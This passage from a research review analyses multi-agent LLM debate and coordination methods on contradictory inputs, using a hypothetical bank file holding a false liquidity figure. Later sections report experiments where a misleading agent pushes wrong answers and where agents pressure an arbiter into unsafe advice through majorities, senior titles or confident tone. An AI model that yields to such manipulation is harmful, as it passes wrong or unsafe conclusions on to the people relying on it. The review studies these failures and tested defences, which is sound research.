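Contradictory inputs make this problem worse, because a false document can mislead every agent in the same way. Suppose three agents must say whether Banco Norte meets the legal minimum for liquidity, and each independently has a probability *q* of believing the blog's 64%. They disagree with probability

$$1 - q^3 - (1-q)^3 = 3q(1-q)$$

The agents disagree 27% of the time whether the blog is unconvincing (*q* = 0.1) or very convincing (*q* = 0.9), so a controller triggered by disagreement would start equally many debates in both cases. It would stop when the agents agree, which is correct when the blog is unconvincing and they agree on the right answer 72.9% of the time, but wrong when the blog is very convincing and they agree on the wrong answer just as often. Hu and colleagues' controller would never act on this question, since a yes-or-no question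 can't produce three different answers.

Confidence has the same weakness if a fluent false document makes a model sure of a wrong answer. Using different models helps only if they judge the document differently. Some of these cases may be worth debating, since debate corrected 17 of Llama's 61 unanimous wrong votes on MuSiQue.

### Signals from the evidence and the reasons

A signal from the input itself could reveal the conflict even when the agents agree. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) partly takes this approach with a controller called MACI, which estimates the quality of the retrieved evidence and the level of disagreement before two agents debate. It then sets how combative the agents should be, from 0.7 if the evidence is good and disagreement is low to 0.9 if the evidence is poor and disagreement is high.

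During the debate, a moderator tracks four signals. The first is the quality of the evidence that the agents cite, and the second is how far the two agents' probabilities for each answer differ:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_A \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A + p_B)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *D* is 0 if the agents assign the same probabilities and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. The third signal is how much of the evidence the agents cite overlaps, and the fourth is a separate model's score for their arguments. When progress slows, the controller makes the agents less combative and raises the standard for evidence. It stops when uncertainty and disagreement have both levelled off and the evidence is good enough.

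In one medical case, GPT-4o initially put 60% on dengue fever, while Gemini proposed only broad categories such as viral infection. Over three rounds, disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and the agents settled on dengue, the correct diagnosis. Across 1,500 cases, MACI's first choice was correct 77.8% of the time, using 18,400 tokens. A debate that stayed equally combative throughout scored 74.1% using 22,600 tokens, and a vote of twenty scored 73.9% using 92,300. The best single model scored 72.1% using 6,800.

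Chang and Chang also tested MACI on political bias in 619 news articles, but their main measure is hard to interpret because it gives higher scores to ratings closer to the political centre. A system that rated every article as neutral would get a perfect score.

MACI's evidence score wouldn't protect Banco Norte either. It measures how similar the cited passages are to a target for the task, which is closer to relevance than to truth. The blog is about the bank's liquidity, so it could score as well as the filing. If both agents cite the blog and adopt its claim, their disagreement is zero and their citations overlap completely, and both signals favor stopping the debate.

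A more direct trigger would compare the claims in the file before any agent answers. The check by He et al. for claims that can't all be true could do this, and it would find both 104% and 64% regardless of what the agents thought of them. But it would require extra calls for every file, and ambiguous names and older figures would trigger it too. The bank study's controller looks for mixed dates, but only after a debate has produced an answer.

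Agents' explanations can also reveal a conflict that isn't visible in their answers. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, tests three controllers modelled on theories of human leadership. A transactional controller accepts answers that meet a standard and sends the others back for revision. A transformational controller sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of enquiry. A situational controller reopens the discussion if the three agents disagree. It can also reopen the discussion when they agree, if all three begin their explanations differently and at least two use words such as "however" or "contradict".

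Kwak compared these controllers with undirected discussion on four kinds of task, including ambiguous stories and social judgments, using gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 4 31B. Every method started from the same first answers, so any difference came from the later rounds. Only the situational controller clearly beat undirected discussion, and it did so in just one of the twelve combinations of model and task, raising Llama's accuracy on social judgments from 43.3% to 51.3%.

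That gain came from reopening two-to-one splits, so it doesn't support the rule for unanimous teams. That rule matters most when the agents share a false document, but it could fail in that case because three agents who trust the blog may never mention the filing.

### When to accept a debate's result

A controller also has to decide whether a debate's answer should replace the original vote. Kwak gives a useful way to calculate this:

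$$\text{gain over the vote} = P(\text{vote wrong}) \times \text{recovery} - P(\text{vote right}) \times \text{breakage}$$

Over all twelve settings, further discussion under the situational controller corrected 14.0% of wrong first votes (the recovery rate) and made 4.1% of right ones wrong (the breakage rate). At these rates, discussion improves accuracy only if the first vote is wrong more than about 23% of the time, and below that the system should keep the vote.

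The same formula explains why debate barely changed accuracy when Llama's votes on MuSiQue were unanimous. Those votes were wrong 48% of the time, and debate corrected 28% of the wrong ones but changed 27% of the right ones to wrong answers. The rates also vary by task. On difficult mathematics, undirected discussion corrected 41% of Llama 4 Scout's wrong votes, while the situational controller corrected only 28%, so adding the controller lowered accuracy.

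The reliability of a changed answer also depends on the models. On StrategyQA, Eo and colleagues counted how many changes corrected an error and how many introduced one. In ordinary debates among copies of GPT-4o-mini, exactly half were corrections, so the new answer was no more likely to be right than the original. In selective debates where the agents shared their confidence, 66% were corrections. With three different models, the share was higher in ordinary debate (69%) than in selective debate (53%).

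ARMOR-MAD stops when its agents agree and MACI stops when further rounds bring little change, but neither condition guarantees a right answer, because agents can agree on a wrong one. The length of a debate is a weak clue to whether its answer is right. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with Llama, debates typically used 547 tokens when they ended in a wrong answer and 475 when they ended in a right one. But two agents that both rely on the blog have little to argue about, so a short debate about Banco Norte could easily end with the wrong ratio.

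## Do the five methods differ on the same contradictory input?

A controller that picks a method for each input is useful only if the methods would produce different results on that input. Most comparisons so far used exam questions or office tasks with no planted contradictions. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing this, though neither included a flat team. De la Chica and colleagues compared a single call, a hierarchy, a debate, an ensemble and an adaptive system on contradictory bank files. The other study compared a single agent, a debate and two kinds of ensemble on business tasks with conflicting objectives.

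### The altered bank files

De la Chica and colleagues at Santander AI Lab started with 50 clean prompts. Each is a request for a bank risk assessment based on figures such as the bank's capital ratio, liquidity ratio and share of bad loans. The team made ten altered versions of each prompt, 500 in all, by adding four stressors, each with a random strength between 0 and 1.

| Stressor | What it adds to the file | Average strength | Standard deviation |
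|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Contradictory claims about the bank's risks | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Overload | Extra ratios, caveats and supervisors' notes | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguity | Unclear names, measures and references | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Outdated information | Old figures and mismatched reporting periods | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Nearly every altered file contains all four stressors, and overload is the strongest on average, so a fall in quality can't be attributed to contradictions alone.

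In one altered version of the Banco Norte file, an internal note puts the bank's capital both comfortably above target and below the level that triggers a recovery plan. A note that contradicts itself gives no reason to prefer either claim, so the best response may be to flag the contradiction. The same version adds unaudited ratios and mixes reporting periods.

All five systems, even the single call, had instructions to deal explicitly with contradictions, overload, ambiguity and outdated figures. This may have narrowed the differences between methods.

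An automatic judge read each prompt and answer and gave the answer four scores from 0 to 1, for coherence, new inferences, contradiction resolution and preservation of the file's structure. It deducted points for unsupported claims, ignoring a contradiction or an old date, and overconfidence about ambiguous points. The judge always gave the same answer the same score, but it had no answer key, so its scores can still be wrong. Neither the description of the experiment nor the appendix names the model behind the agents, so it's hard to tell how far the results apply to newer models.

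### A loss of about a third

The table gives the average of the four scores.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Clean files | Altered files | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | 1 | 0.8309 | 0.5663 | 31.8% |
| Adaptive control | 4 or more | 0.8206 | 0.5532 | 32.6% |
| Debate with assigned sides | 3 | 0.8339 | 0.5527 | 33.7% |
| Hierarchy | 5 | 0.8139 | 0.5473 | 32.8% |
| Ensemble with an aggregator | 4 | 0.8400 | 0.5426 | 35.4% |

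On the altered files, the best and worst systems' scores differ by only 0.024. The stressors lowered every system's score by at least 0.26, more than ten times that difference.

The single call scored highest on the altered files and was the cheapest system. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result when single-agent and multi-agent systems are allowed the same number of thinking tokens. In the bank study, the single call scored highest even though the other systems made three to five times as many calls.

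The adaptive system beat the plain debate by only 0.0005, so adding the controller made practically no difference to average quality.

The ensemble scored highest on clean files and lowest on altered ones. Its clean score comes from only 50 prompts and may have been high by chance, which could explain part of its larger drop. The result is also weak evidence about majority voting, because this ensemble uses a model to merge three written reports.

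De la Chica and colleagues don't give margins of error for these averages or test the differences between them. The fit statistics in their appendix suggest that a difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly 0.01, if the 500 altered prompts are treated as independent. The single call's lead over the ensemble could be real, although it is the largest of the ten differences between pairs of methods. The four multi-agent systems differ by at most 0.011, which could easily be chance.

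De la Chica and colleagues also don't report contradiction resolution, the most relevant score here, separately for each method. A method could therefore have handled contradictions better than the others but averaged no higher because it scored lower on coherence or structure.

The ratings for Banco Norte give a more concrete picture.

| Arrangement | Clean file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | Moderate | Moderate to high |
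| Hierarchy | Moderate to high | High |
| Debate | Moderate, negative outlook | Moderate to high |
| Adaptive control | Moderate (amber) | Heightened monitoring, negative bias |
| Ensemble | Moderate to high | High |

Every system was more cautious with the altered file than with the clean one. The hierarchy and the ensemble gave the altered file the most severe ratings, but they had done the same with the clean file, so the contradictions didn't cause that difference. It's unclear which rating is best. Unreliable information can justify caution, but a supervisor wouldn't want to rate a bank more severely just because someone added confused notes to its file.

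### Stress inferred from the scores

De la Chica and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether stress produces variation that a system could later learn from, rather than to rank the systems by quality. Their framework, CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation), takes its name from "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder. It estimates in three steps how much stress each system seems to have experienced.

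1. For each system and each of the four scores, they fit an equation that predicts the score from the strengths of the four stressors. Each equation has 17 coefficients, so that stressors can have curved effects and can strengthen or weaken one another.
2. They run the equations backwards. For each answer, a search finds the four strengths that best explain the scores it received. A penalty discourages strengths that are far from those in the prompt's design.
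3. They call the result the "observed" stress and compare its spread over all the prompts with the spread of the designed stress.

Suppose conflict is the only stressor, and the equation predicts a score of 0.9 − 0.5*ψ* for a conflict of strength *ψ*. The answer for a file with a conflict strength of 0.4 should then score 0.7. If it scores 0.6 instead, the equation gives a strength of 0.6, which is more conflict than the file contained. If it scores 0.8, the equation gives 0.2. With the study's penalty weight of 0.05, these estimates become 0.57 and 0.23.

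Observed stress is therefore another way of expressing the judge's scores rather than a direct measurement. De la Chica and colleagues warn against relying on it for any single answer.

### The Jensen gap is a change in variance

To compare the two spreads, de la Chica and colleagues define a distributional Jensen gap. Let *X* be the designed strengths of the four stressors, each with ½ subtracted, and let *X̂* be the observed ones. For a convex function *φ*, the gap is

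$$G = \bigl(E[\phi(\hat X)] - \phi(E[\hat X])\bigr) - \bigl(E[\phi(X)] - \phi(E[X])\bigr)$$

Jensen's inequality guarantees that neither bracket is negative. De la Chica and colleagues choose the squared norm for *φ*, which adds up the squares of the four numbers. Each bracket is then a total variance, and the formula reduces to

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathrm{Var}(\hat X_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$$

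For example, suppose two files have designed conflict strengths of 0.3 and 0.5, which become −0.2 and 0 after subtracting ½. The squares of these values average 0.02 and the square of their average is 0.01, so the bracket is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, the variance of the two numbers. If the observed strengths are 0.2 and 0.6, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The gap between the two results is 0.03 because the observed strengths are further apart.

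If the observed strengths were 0.6 and 0.8 instead, both files would seem much harder than designed, but the variance would still be 0.01 and the gap would be zero. CAFE classifies a system as resilient if its gap is between −0.01 and 0.01, so a system would count as resilient even if every file seemed harder for it by the same amount.

| Arrangement | Jensen gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.0975 | 0.0822 to 0.1146 |
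| Hierarchy | 0.0867 | 0.0719 to 0.1014 |
| Adaptive control | 0.0809 | 0.0667 to 0.0956 |
| Single-call baseline | 0.0787 | 0.0661 to 0.0935 |
| Debate | 0.0780 | 0.0647 to 0.0927 |

The designed variance is about 0.186, so the observed stress varies 42% to 52% more than the designed stress. All the gaps are above 0.01, and de la Chica and colleagues conclude that all five systems are in an "antifragility-compatible" regime. They add that no system improved under stress. In their view, a positive gap means stress produces structured variation, which a later system might use to send high-conflict files to debate or files with old figures to a date check.

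The figures don't establish a ranking. Every interval overlaps every other, and even the largest difference, between the ensemble and the debate, is only about 1.8 standard errors, assuming the two estimates are independent. All the systems received the same prompts, so de la Chica and colleagues could have compared them prompt by prompt, which might have given a clearer answer.

### A gap from noise alone

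A more serious difficulty is that random variation in the scores can produce a positive gap by itself. Return to the example with one stressor, and let each score differ from its prediction by a random error *ε* with variance *σ*². If the predicted score falls by *b* for each unit of stress and the penalty has weight *λ*, the observed stress is

$$\hat\psi = \psi - \frac{b\,\varepsilon}{b^2 + \lambda}$$

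If the errors are unrelated to the designed stress, the gap is

$$G = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{(b^2+\lambda)^2}$$

This is positive whenever the equation predicts the scores imperfectly, even if the system responds to stress exactly as designed. With *b* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.05 and a typical error of 0.1, the gap is 0.028. Four such stressors would total 0.11, more than any gap in the study. The real equations are more complicated, and the search can't go below 0 or above 1, which limits the spread. But the typical prediction errors were between 0.104 and 0.129, so such noise could account for much of the result.

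The differences between systems also fit this explanation. Across the five systems, the correlation between the gap and the typical prediction error is 0.92, but five points are very few, and the ensemble, which has the largest gap and the largest prediction error, strongly influences that figure.

De la Chica and colleagues first define the gap with a smooth function that maps designed stress to observed stress, which would average out much of the noise. But they describe calculating the reported gaps from the individual reconstructions. They get their intervals by resampling the same data 500 times. Every resample contains the same kind of noise, so an interval above zero doesn't rule this explanation out.

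The study has no control for reconstruction noise. De la Chica and colleagues could have run each system several times on one file and measured how much the observed stress varied. They could also have simulated scores from the fitted equations, added random errors, and checked whether the gap stayed at zero.

### Which stressor produces the widest spread

De la Chica and colleagues also measure how much more the observed stress varies for each stressor. The table gives the increase in standard deviation.

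| Arrangement | Conflict | Overload | Ambiguity | Outdated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | 0.0474 | 0.0178 | 0.0602 | 0.0457 |
| Hierarchy | 0.0568 | 0.0169 | 0.0614 | 0.0513 |
| Debate | 0.0597 | 0.0238 | 0.0279 | 0.0538 |
| Adaptive control | 0.0372 | 0.0284 | 0.0497 | 0.0576 |
| Ensemble | 0.0563 | 0.0372 | 0.0607 | 0.0517 |

The debate has the widest spread on conflict, the adaptive system on outdated information, and the ensemble on overload. De la Chica and colleagues link the first two results to the systems' designs, since debaters argue opposite sides and the controller looks for mixed dates.

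These links are weak. On conflict, the debate is only 0.0029 ahead of the hierarchy, whose specialists don't argue with one another, and the table has no margins of error. The adaptive system also begins with a debate, yet it has the narrowest spread on conflict. If arguing opposite sides caused the wide spread, the adaptive system's controller must have narrowed it, but de la Chica and colleagues don't test this.

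The conflict column also depends on the contradiction resolution score, which De la Chica and colleagues' equations predict worst. The equations explain only 24% to 35% of the variation in this score, compared with 67% to 72% for preservation of structure. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of judging how well an answer reconciles two claims.

Even a precise measurement of spread wouldn't show which system resolves contradictions best. Suppose one system rejects the blog's 64% every time and another rejects it half the time. The second would have a wider spread of scores, but a bank supervisor would prefer the first. The spread might help a controller if it predicted which files a particular method could repair. De la Chica and colleagues leave that to future work, and acknowledge that they tested only one field and used only one automatic judge.

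### Conflicting objectives in business tasks

The second study, *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems* (Tuan, 2026), compares methods on a wider range of work. It uses 30 tasks from six industries, including banking and insurance in Vietnam, with one task per industry in each of five classes. Tuan ran every task three times with each combination of four methods and four models, and a Claude Sonnet model scored all 1,440 answers.

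Consensus and synthesis are both ensemble methods. Consensus collects independent proposals and picks a shared or majority recommendation, while synthesis merges the proposals into one answer. In debate, opposing positions go before an arbiter, as in the bank study. The baseline is a single agent.

Tuan preregistered a prediction for each class before the experiment. The table compares these predictions with the method that scored highest for each model.

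| Task class | Prediction | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk decisions under uncertainty | Consensus | Single agent | Consensus | Single agent | Debate |
| Conflicting objectives | Debate | Single agent | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| New designs | Synthesis | Consensus | Synthesis | Synthesis | Consensus |
| Compliance checks | Consensus | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent |
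| Ambiguous requirements | Synthesis | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Single agent |

Tuan added the OpenAI model after fixing the design. For the three original models, the predicted method came first in three of fifteen cases and tied for first, to four decimal places, in another. Picking one of the four methods at random would be right in about four of the fifteen. Over all twenty cases, consensus came first nine times, the single agent eight times, synthesis twice and debate once.

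Tuan therefore reports that his original hypothesis failed. After the results were in, he devised a looser test that counts a method as near-best if it scores within 0.10 points of the highest score. All the predictions pass this test, but on the conflicting-objective tasks so does every method with every model, even the lowest-scoring method. The looser test therefore gives no reason to prefer debate on those tasks.

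The original hypothesis was also hard to satisfy because it required debate to beat the best alternative by 0.10. With three of the models, that alternative scored above 0.90 on these tasks, so debate would have needed a score above 1.

### Debate comes last on conflicting objectives

Each average below covers 18 answers, from three runs of six tasks. The last column gives the 95% interval for debate's score minus the best alternative's score.

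| Model | Single agent | Consensus | Debate | Synthesis | Debate minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.9181 | 0.9118 | 0.8579 | 0.8812 | −0.113 to −0.025 |
| Qwen | 0.8979 | 0.9229 | 0.8722 | 0.8993 | −0.076 to −0.028 |
| Sonnet | 0.8778 | 0.8799 | 0.8567 | 0.8744 | −0.045 to −0.004 |
| OpenAI | 0.9340 | 0.9458 | 0.9250 | 0.9410 | −0.038 to −0.006 |

Tuan predicted that debate would score highest on these tasks, but it came last with all four models. The intervals for the difference between debate and the best alternative are all below zero. They slightly overstate the certainty, because Tuan picked the best alternative after seeing the scores and treated three runs of one task as separate evidence. A broader test for any difference among the four methods was significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Sonnet or OpenAI.

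To explain the losses, Tuan examined the 33 multi-agent answers that scored at least 0.05 below the single agent's answer to the same task. Debate produced 18 of them, synthesis 12 and consensus three. The judge had scored 25 of the 33 on four measures, and metric accuracy was the weakest in 23 of those. Metric accuracy averaged 0.71, while the other three measures averaged between 0.81 and 0.93. The answers were coherent but often left out benchmarks, ratios or target thresholds.

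In one hospital task, the finance director wants to cut spending on agency nurses by 20%, while clinicians warn of more falls and readmissions. One of Gemma's debates scored 0.475, compared with 0.9125 for the single agent. According to the judge, the answer didn't mention the staffing ratio, falls, readmissions, patient-survey scores or how ill the patients were. This answer accounts for about two fifths of the gap between debate and the single agent with Gemma.

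An arbiter that condenses two opposing speeches into a verdict could easily lose such details. Debate may suit choosing between two incompatible options better than producing a plan with targets. Tuan therefore proposes splitting the class, with debate for the first kind of task and consensus or synthesis for the second. He formed this idea after seeing the results and gives no separate scores for the two kinds, so his conclusion that debate suits the first kind is still untested.

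These tasks also differ from contradictory inputs. Both sides of the hospital's dispute may be right about the facts, since nurses can be too expensive while patients are at risk, and the difficulty is balancing cost against patient safety. For Banco Norte, the filing's 104% and the blog's 64% can't both be the current ratio, and one side of a debate might win by showing that the blog copied another bank's figure. Debate's poor result on trade-offs is therefore weak evidence against using it in the Banco Norte case.

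The class on ambiguous requirements is closer to an ambiguous input. In that class, the predicted synthesis was never more than 0.015 behind the best method, and the methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount for any of the four models.

### How much depends on the judge

Tuan also had GPT-5.1 score 480 of the answers with the same instructions, and the correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.40. He attributes the low correlation to GPT-5.1 being more lenient, but adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change it. Because the judges agree so loosely, the differences of 0.02 to 0.06 between methods may depend on which judge scores the answers. Tuan reports GPT-5.1's scores for each method only on the compliance tasks, so we don't know whether it would also rank debate last on conflicting objectives.

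The result for compliance checks is more robust. Both judges gave the single agent the highest score with the three original models, although they often disagreed on the order of the other methods. Tuan found 62 multi-agent answers that fell well below the single agent's, and the judge had flagged incorrect legal or sanctions references in every one. Many got the main threshold right but added material that the task didn't require.

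Some of this loss may come from the scoring. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026), a study of the same software platform, measures regulatory compliance as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cited regulations that are on the reference list}}{\text{all cited regulations}}$$

An answer with two listed regulations would score 1, but adding three unlisted ones would lower the score to 0.40, even if all three were relevant. Many of Tuan's low compliance scores are simple fractions that this formula would produce, such as 0.40, 0.57 and 0.67. If he used it, any method that merges several proposals would tend to lose points for length.

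That study also suggests that the information agents receive can matter more than how they work together. With Claude Sonnet 4, supplying structured facts about an industry raised metric accuracy from 0.372 to 0.740. No two methods differed by more than about 0.06 on Tuan's conflicting-objective tasks, where metric accuracy was the main weakness. The two sets of tasks differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but giving every agent the relevant benchmarks might help debate more than changing its rules.

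Tuan doesn't specify the versions of his models. Besides Claude Sonnet 4, the other study used Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B, and he may have used the same ones.

### Differences that an average can hide

Methods with similar average scores can still behave differently. *OrgAgent* (2026) tested a single agent, flat teams and hierarchies on questions that the accompanying text couldn't answer, so the right response was to decline. The single agent never declined, the flat teams did so at most 3.02% of the time, and the hierarchies did so between 19.39% and 39.78% of the time. Missing information is a different problem from contradictory information, and a system that declines more often may also refuse questions it could have answered. Even so, the bank study's average of four scores could hide a similarly large difference in how the systems treated the self-contradictory note about capital.

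A more direct test would plant one false figure in each file, give every method the same model and token budget, and count how often the false figure affects the final rating. If one method rejects the false figure in 60% of files and another in 65%, the test would need about 1,500 files per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It might need fewer if both methods read the same files.

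## Does a wrong message spread or get corrected?

When one agent accepts a false figure, the final rating depends on what the other agents do with it. If the liquidity specialist sends out the mistaken 140% for Banco Norte, another agent that has read the filing can correct it. But the others could also copy the 140% into their own reports, and an agent that had the right figure might drop it because the others now have the wrong one. Experiments have found both outcomes, and which is more common depends on the models and on whether any agent can still check the filing.

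### Counting changes of answer

An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others hold a different one, regardless of how good their reasons are. Conformity does no harm when the others are right, and final accuracy can hide it because accuracy reflects only the net change. Suppose 100 agents judge whether Banco Norte meets the legal minimum, and the number of correct answers rises from 60 to 63 after a discussion. Three agents may have corrected themselves while the rest kept their answers. Or 12 of the 40 wrong agents may have become right while 9 of the 60 right agents became wrong, in which case 9 of the 21 changes did harm.

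Kwak's recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) and breakage rate (the share of right answers lost) distinguish these cases. Recovery is 7.5% and breakage is zero in the first case, compared with 30% and 15% in the second.

A high breakage rate doesn't prove conformity, because an agent can also give up a right answer when a mistaken argument convinces it or when its second attempt at the problem goes differently. To isolate conformity, a researcher has to keep the arguments the same and vary only how many agents, or which agents, make them.

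### Wrong majorities in logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents debate logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each puzzle quotes several characters, and the agents must work out everyone's role. Debate has a good chance of working here because agents can check any argument against the quoted statements.

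In the default setup, three agents built on GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first assign all the roles independently. They then discuss one character at a time, and each agent may revise its answer for that character. A vote settles each role at the end, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 breaks ties. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Characters in puzzle | Group before | Group after | Average agent before | Average agent after |
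|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.33 | 69.33 | 35.33 | 77.11 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 46.67 | 27.11 | 55.56 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 36.00 | 22.66 | 44.89 |

The urn model of Choi and colleagues, in which discussion adds nothing on average, can't account for gains this large. The group scores probably overstate the gains, since the group started well below its average member, perhaps because many of the first votes ended in unbroken ties. The agents' individual scores, which ties don't affect, still rose by 22 to 42 points. But the debate also made each agent work through the puzzle one character at a time, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that extra reasoning from the effect of exchanging views.

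Wu and colleagues also tracked how agents changed their answers during discussion. Agents that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

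Wu and colleagues attribute the low correction rates to majority pressure, but the figures don't establish this. These agents had chosen the wrong answer themselves before the discussion began and may have trusted their own reasoning. Agents abandoning a correct minority answer would be better evidence of conformity. Wu and colleagues report that agents kept correct minority answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, which suggests that conformity was limited.

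The quality of the arguments seems to have mattered too. Agents that followed arguments DeepSeek-R1 rated highly ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most models that ignored them were right less than 55% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 may have given higher ratings to arguments with correct conclusions, which would make the link partly circular.

### One unreliable participant

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one of three agents argues for a wrong answer. The agents debate over five rounds, revising their answers in response to one another. The effect was largest when agents built on Llama 3.1 70B answered 262 hard competition mathematics questions. The researchers replaced one of the three agents with gpt-oss-120b, which either answered honestly or misled the others. The middle columns of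 the table describe the honest agents' first revision, as a percentage of all their chances to revise, and the last column gives their accuracy after the final round.

| Third participant | Changed answer | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 42 |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42.2 | 27.3 | 14.8 | 71 |
| Misleading gpt-oss | 44.2 | 4.4 | 39.8 | 22 |

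Nilayam and colleagues emphasise the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer, which was 89% with three Llamas, 35% with an honest gpt-oss and 90% with a misleading one. This share does not reflect how often agents change their answers. The misleading agent raised the share by only 0.9 points compared with three Llamas, but it more than tripled the number of harmful changes, and final accuracy fell by 20 points.

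The choice of measure affects the paper's advice about adding an unfamiliar model to a debate. The paper's break-even probability is the benefit of an honest participant divided by the sum of that benefit and the harm of a misleading one. With the paper's measure, this is 53.9/54.8, so adding the model would be worthwhile unless it is more than 98% likely to mislead. With final accuracy, an honest model adds 29 points and a misleading one subtracts 20, so the break-even probability drops to 59%.

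Their share of harmful changes also includes moves from one wrong answer to another. To count only lost right answers, the researchers took the questions that every honest agent first got right and measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong. This flip rate was 13.6% with three honest Llamas, so agents lost right answers even without a misleading agent in the group. It rose to 30.8% when one of the three Llamas was misleading, then fell to 6.1% when an honest gpt-oss replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas.

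They conclude that a different honest model can defend a debate against a misleading participant. The experiment gives this some support, but the 6.1% includes gpt-oss's own answers, so part of the improvement may only reflect that gpt-oss is harder to mislead than the Llama it replaced. Tracking only the answers of the one remaining honest Llama would have been a fairer test. With GPT-4.1, a misleading participant raised the flip rate only from 8.7% to 9.1% on the same mathematics questions, but from 0.4% to 7.3% on university-level science questions.

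### The same documents with different speakers

In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating conformity by keeping the documents fixed and changing the speakers. They wrote 100 cases in which safe and unsafe advice conflict, and ran seven versions of each, for a total of 700 debates. The versions differ in how many agents support the unsafe advice, whether one of its supporters has a senior title, and how confidently its supporters speak. Each agent first writes a position from its own share of the documents. The agents then question one another and revise their positions, and an arbiter makes the decision.

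The table shows how often, in percent, a DeepSeek model adopted the unsafe advice. The last column is for an arbiter that first makes a decision from the documents alone. It then reads a transcript without names, titles or claims of certainty, and may change its decision only if the transcript contains new evidence.

| Support for the unsafe advice | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, documents judged first |
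|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral debate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ordinary agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent with a senior title | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| Agents who sound certain | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| A majority | 68 | 100 | 2 |

A single model with the same documents never adopted the unsafe advice, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B adopted it every time with an unsafe majority of five agents. Instructing the arbiter to resist peer pressure didn't solve the problem, because the arbiter then produced unreadable output in 81% of cases.

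These results are more about the arbiter than the debaters, because the agents that supported the unsafe advice had instructions to do so. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having more agents on one side. The documents are the same in each case, but in the majority version three agents receive the unsafe document and only two receive safe ones or warnings, so the arbiter also reads more material in favour of the unsafe advice.

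Mao and colleagues also leave it unclear whether the ordinary arbiter has access to the documents. Their formal description gives it both the documents and the transcript, but they later describe arbiters that rely on the dialogue alone. If it had the documents, it ignored them whenever the majority contradicted them. Otherwise, it had only the speakers' accounts, and much of the remedy's success may come from letting it read the documents.

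A test of the remedy's parts fits the second reading. With the full remedy, the arbiter adopted unsafe advice in at most 5% of cases in any version. It did so in up to 16% of cases without the first judgement, and in up to 4% without the removal of names and titles. The arbiter still receives the documents when it skips the first judgement, which could explain why the rate stayed far below 100%.

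### The position of an answer

Agents can also follow an answer because of where it appears. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise once. The researchers used an answer key to place the agents with right answers last. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 41.2% to 64.0% on logical deduction and from 25.2% to 48.0% on recognising geometric shapes. GPT-4o-mini gained only 3.2 and 4.0 points on the same tasks.

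Agents favored later answers whether they were right or wrong. In a separate test on three questions, 20 later answers were enough to cause a 50% change in the outcome against 40 earlier ones. Each answer contained the same reasons wherever it appeared, so the quality of those reasons doesn't explain the preference. Wu and colleagues found no significant effect of "debate order", but they used the term for the order in which agents discussed the characters.

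In real use, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the answer with the most agreement last. With Qwen2.5-3B, this added 8.8 points on deduction and 3.2 on shapes, though voting without debate still scored slightly higher on both. The rule also gives the majority extra influence. If three agents have read copies of the blog and one has read the filing, the blog's 64% gets both the most votes and the best position.

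### Two opposite rankings

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) provides the best-known ranking of group structures by how well they limit the damage from a faulty agent. The researchers made one agent in each of six systems unreliable, either by changing its instructions or by inserting mistakes into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and did programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. Scores fell by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next.

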